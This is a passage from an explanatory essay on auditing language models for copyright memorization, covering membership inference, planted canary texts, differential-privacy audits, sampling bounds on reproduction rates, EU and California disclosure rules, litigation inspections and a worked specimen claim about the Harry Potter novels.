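Nvidia doesn't claim that its system can resist sophisticated physical tampering. This is a serious gap in an audit, because the developer being audited often owns the machines or rents them from a business partner. Hardware records and cryptographic proofs also show only which files the model trained on, so an auditor must still search those files for the novel.

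### Why membership inference cannot replace records

If a company refuses to open its records, an author can test the model itself. Membership inference usually checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than would be expected if it had not been trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a test can't support an accusation. The accuser has to show that the test rarely flags a model that did *not* train on the text. Measuring this directly would mean training the model again without the text, which an outsider can't do. The researchers examine three substitutes and reject each of them:

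- The accuser can compare the text with others published after training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may find the older text more familiar even if it never trained on it.
- The accuser can use only texts from just before and just after the end of training. This works for very few texts, and the developer may have collected that source months earlier.
- The accuser can compare the published text with unpublished alternatives. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find the "Harry Potter" version more probable, because so many people have written about Harry Potter.

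In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which an auditor tells the jury that a test has identified the claimant's data as training data. The company replies by showing that the test also flags similar items that were not in its training data.

A developer trying to prove innocence has the opposite problem, because the tests miss too much. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights to measure how well the strongest tests could work. For each target, they trained 128 comparison models on random halves of a dataset, so they knew how models behaved with and without each text. They scored the test by how often it ranked a random training text above a random text left out of training.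 Guessing would score 0.5.

The test scored below 0.7 on every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, and 0.553 on the largest. When the researchers trained a smaller model with two passes through half the data, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well the test worked on a text and how easily they could extract that text. So a company could truthfully report that one of the best known tests found no sign of a novel in its model's training data, but this would be weak evidence that the model could not reproduce the novel. Models with hundreds of billions of weights may behave differently, but training 128 comparison models of that size is infeasible.

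Zhang and colleagues do accept long word-for-word extraction as proof of training.

### Testing claims about the weights

Failed extraction attempts can't establish a developer's claim that a model's weights hold no copy of the training data, because extraction gives only a lower bound on memorization. Texts planted in the training data provide better evidence because the tester controls the randomness.

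Suppose a publisher picks a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of a web page. After a company releases a model, the publisher ranks all one billion possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. If the model did not train on the page, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top 1,000 is one in a million. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If the publisher chooses the text at random from a set X and accuses the developer only when the text ranks in the top k, then

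false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

A publisher can test whether a model was trained on its pages by hiding text in them. This requires no comparison models or knowledge of the training data. But the test works only if nobody else copies or discusses the hidden text, and the developer's cleaning software may remove it. The result is also evidence only about the pages that contained the text. Publishers can also mark the writing by slightly favouring words from a secret list, which a test can detect even when only 5% of the training text carries the mark. Novelists are unlikely to accept this, because software would choose some of their words.

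Auditors can use planted texts to check claims of differential privacy, which limits how much one training item can change the probability of any result. An auditor might write 2,000 texts, flip a coin for each and add those that come up heads to the training data. Afterwards, the auditor examines the model and guesses which texts went in. If δ is negligible, the privacy guarantee means that each guess is right with probability at most

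e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 88% at ε = 2. Suppose the auditor guesses only about the 100 clearest cases and gets 97 right. The chance of doing this well at ε = 2 is about one in 600, so the claimed figure is almost certainly wrong, perhaps because a programming error left out some of the noise.

If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the result is compatible with ε = 2, but also with a much larger ε, since a better test might have got 99 right. An audit of this kind can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm it. The number of guesses also limits which values it can refute. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would rule out only values of ε below about 3.5, at 95% confidence.

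Confirming ε requires the developer to prove that training followed the private procedure. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to do this with ordinary graphics processors. A protected processor generates the random noise and keeps the model's state, while the graphics processors do the heavy computation. The protected processor recomputes a random part of their work to catch cheating. Liang and colleagues report that a purely cryptographic proof of private training can take about 100 hours even for a small collection of images.

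The zkLLMPoT system could let outsiders learn how likely a model with private weights is to complete a passage from a novel. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment that ties it to one set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test passages, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company calculates the model's total loss v on each passage and proves that the figure is correct without revealing the weights. For a 50-token target, the probability of an exact copy is e^−v, so a loss above about 13.8 means less than one chance in a million.

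In benchmarks of the main operations, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that speed, testing all 27,000 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby* separately on the larger model would take about six weeks. The proof applies to a rounded copy of the weights, and rounding can bring back text that unlearning had suppressed. It also doesn't show that the public chatbot runs on the weights the company committed to.

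### Counting reproductions in a sample

A claim about outputs is the easiest to test, because an auditor can send prompts to the service and count the copies. Suppose the auditor draws n prompts at random and finds none. The highest reproduction rate p that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The table shows what different samples would establish for a service that gives a billion replies a day.

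| Prompts sampled | Reproductions found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Reproductions a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 4.7 per million | 4,700 |
| 20 million | 0 | 0.15 per million | 150 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 1 per billion | 1 |

These limits hold only for prompts like those in the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns a particular novel, a million prompts will include about ten such requests. If none of the ten replies copies the novel, the reproduction rate for people who ask about it could still be as high as 26%. An auditor who cares about one work therefore needs a separate sample of prompts about it.

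Repeating prompts can make a test look stronger than it is. If an auditor sends a million different prompts, sampled at random from those users send, and finds no copies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 outputs per million are copies. Sending 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each also produces a million outputs, but even if 3 in every 1,000 user prompts reproduced a work every time, this test would have a 5% chance of finding no copies. The limit is therefore 0.3%, a thousand times weaker. The auditor must also allow for copies that the matching program misses. If it catches only 80% of them, a limit of 3 per million becomes 3.75 per million.

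Random sampling of ordinary traffic gives almost no information about determined users. Few people ask a chatbot to continue a novel hundreds of times in a row, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a random sample would probably contain no such conversation.

### What the law asks developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can show they comply with the first duty. Its copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs when they collect web pages, to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures against infringing outputs, and to handle complaints from rightsholders. The chapter sets no match length, maximum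 rate or test. It also states that following the code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law.

The code's third draft, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, called for reasonable efforts against memorization that leads a model to produce infringing outputs repeatedly. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version of July 2025 has no measure aimed at memorization in the model itself. A signatory could apparently meet the commitment on outputs with filters alone and, under the Munich court's reasoning, still infringe in Germany.

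Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer's training summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. The developer lists its main datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. If a developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

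This list is useful to an author who wants to show access, since a well-known pirate library could appear on it. It can't show that a work is absent, because the work may be on a small site in the other 90%. The European Commission says it won't check whether a developer used particular works. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they collected content from a given domain, but this is voluntary.

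California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must disclose the sources, whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. Nearly every large model is trained on some copyrighted material, so the copyright disclosure tells an individual author little about whether their own work was used.

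Another California bill, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask whether a developer had used their works. The state Assembly passed it in 2025, but the Senate did not vote on it that year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed it, arguing that small developers could not identify the owner of every text on the web. That objection is strong against a duty to list every protected work in advance, but weaker against a duty to answer a question about one text the owner supplies, because an index can find exact copies in seconds.

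The US Copyright Office's 2025 report counts effective guardrails in a developer's favour but sets no threshold for effectiveness, so each side in a lawsuit will need its own measurements.

### Inspection in litigation

Courts can order much more disclosure than these rules require. In a suit by book authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives could examine OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. The representatives could take notes but not copy the data.

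In the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' experts two virtual machines on which to search its data. According to a letter that the newspapers' lawyers sent to the court in November 2024, the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts could not use it to show where the articles had gone. OpenAI disputed this account. The experts had relied on the defendant's machines to store their records, which a neutral custodian could have kept safe.

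A magistrate judge in the same litigation later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If an expert searched a random sample of that size and found no copied article, the upper limit on the copying rate would be about 150 per billion replies. But the logs record only what users received, after any filters in use at the time, so they can't show what the weights contain.

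### Cohen's indemnity rule

Cohen proposes that when a user of a model infringes a copyright, the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Otherwise, the user should bear the risk.

The rule follows from the clean-room theorem, which allows at most one item in the training data to stem from each protected work. Nobody can check whether a user was blameless, but experts for each side can search the training data, count the items that stem from the copied work and testify about their findings.

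Many AI companies already promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, with exceptions such as OpenAI's for outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other products. A court may have to reconstruct how the customer made the disputed work to apply such an exception, whereas Cohen's rule doesn't depend on what the customer did. A provider can also decide how much to spend on cleaning its data by comparing the expense with the likely claims, or require a data supplier to cover the losses.

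If training is not private, a model may memorize a text that occurs only once, and under the rule the user would pay for copying that came entirely from the model. The provider could fix this by agreeing to pay whenever the copied passage occurs in its data at all. Counting is also difficult, because experts can find exact copies with an index but may disagree about which other items derive from the work.

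### A specimen claim

Suppose a company wants to make a claim about the Harry Potter novels, which models memorize unusually well. It can make a precise claim about its model's outputs, but it can't honestly say that the model had no access to the novels, or prove that the weights hold no copy. The company and the figures below are invented. The company tests two samples and wants 95% confidence that both limits hold, so it needs 97.5% confidence in each. For a limit of one in a million, that raises the required sample from 3 million prompts to 3.7 million.

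1. This claim covers the English text of J. K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels, in the first British and first American editions. The auditor holds all 14 texts. The claim does not cover translations, films or companion books.
2. A reply reproduces a novel if it contains a run of at least 50 words that matches the text with no more than five words inserted, deleted or replaced. Words that the user supplied in the conversation do not count. The claim does not cover paraphrases or new stories that use the characters or plot.
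3. The claim applies to version 7.2 of the company's chatbot, in its own app, with the output filter switched on. It does not apply to fine-tuned models, and it lapses if the company changes the weights, their rounding or the filter.
4. The company trained the model on web pages that quote the novels. The auditor searched the complete training data and found 50-character strings from the novels in 61,000 documents. The company does not claim that the model had no access to the novels or that its weights hold no copy.
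5. The auditor drew two random samples from the prompts that users sent in November 2026, taking at most one prompt from each user. The first sample contained 3.7 million prompts of every kind. The second contained 3.7 million prompts that mention the novels, their author or their main characters. The auditor sent each prompt to the chatbot once and found no reproduction.
6. With 95% confidence, fewer than one reply in a million reproduces a novel, both for prompts of every kind and for prompts about the novels. This limit applies to prompts like those that users sent in November 2026.
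7. Four researchers also spent 200 hours trying to extract the novels. They obtained three passages, the longest of 140 words. The company sets no limit on what a determined user could extract.
8. The author, her publishers and any court may inspect the matching program and the auditor's results, search the training data under supervision, and have the auditor test up to 100,000 prompts of their own.
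9. If the chatbot reproduces one of the novels for a user who did not ask for its text, the company will pay any damages that the user owes, provided that the copied passage occurs in the training data.
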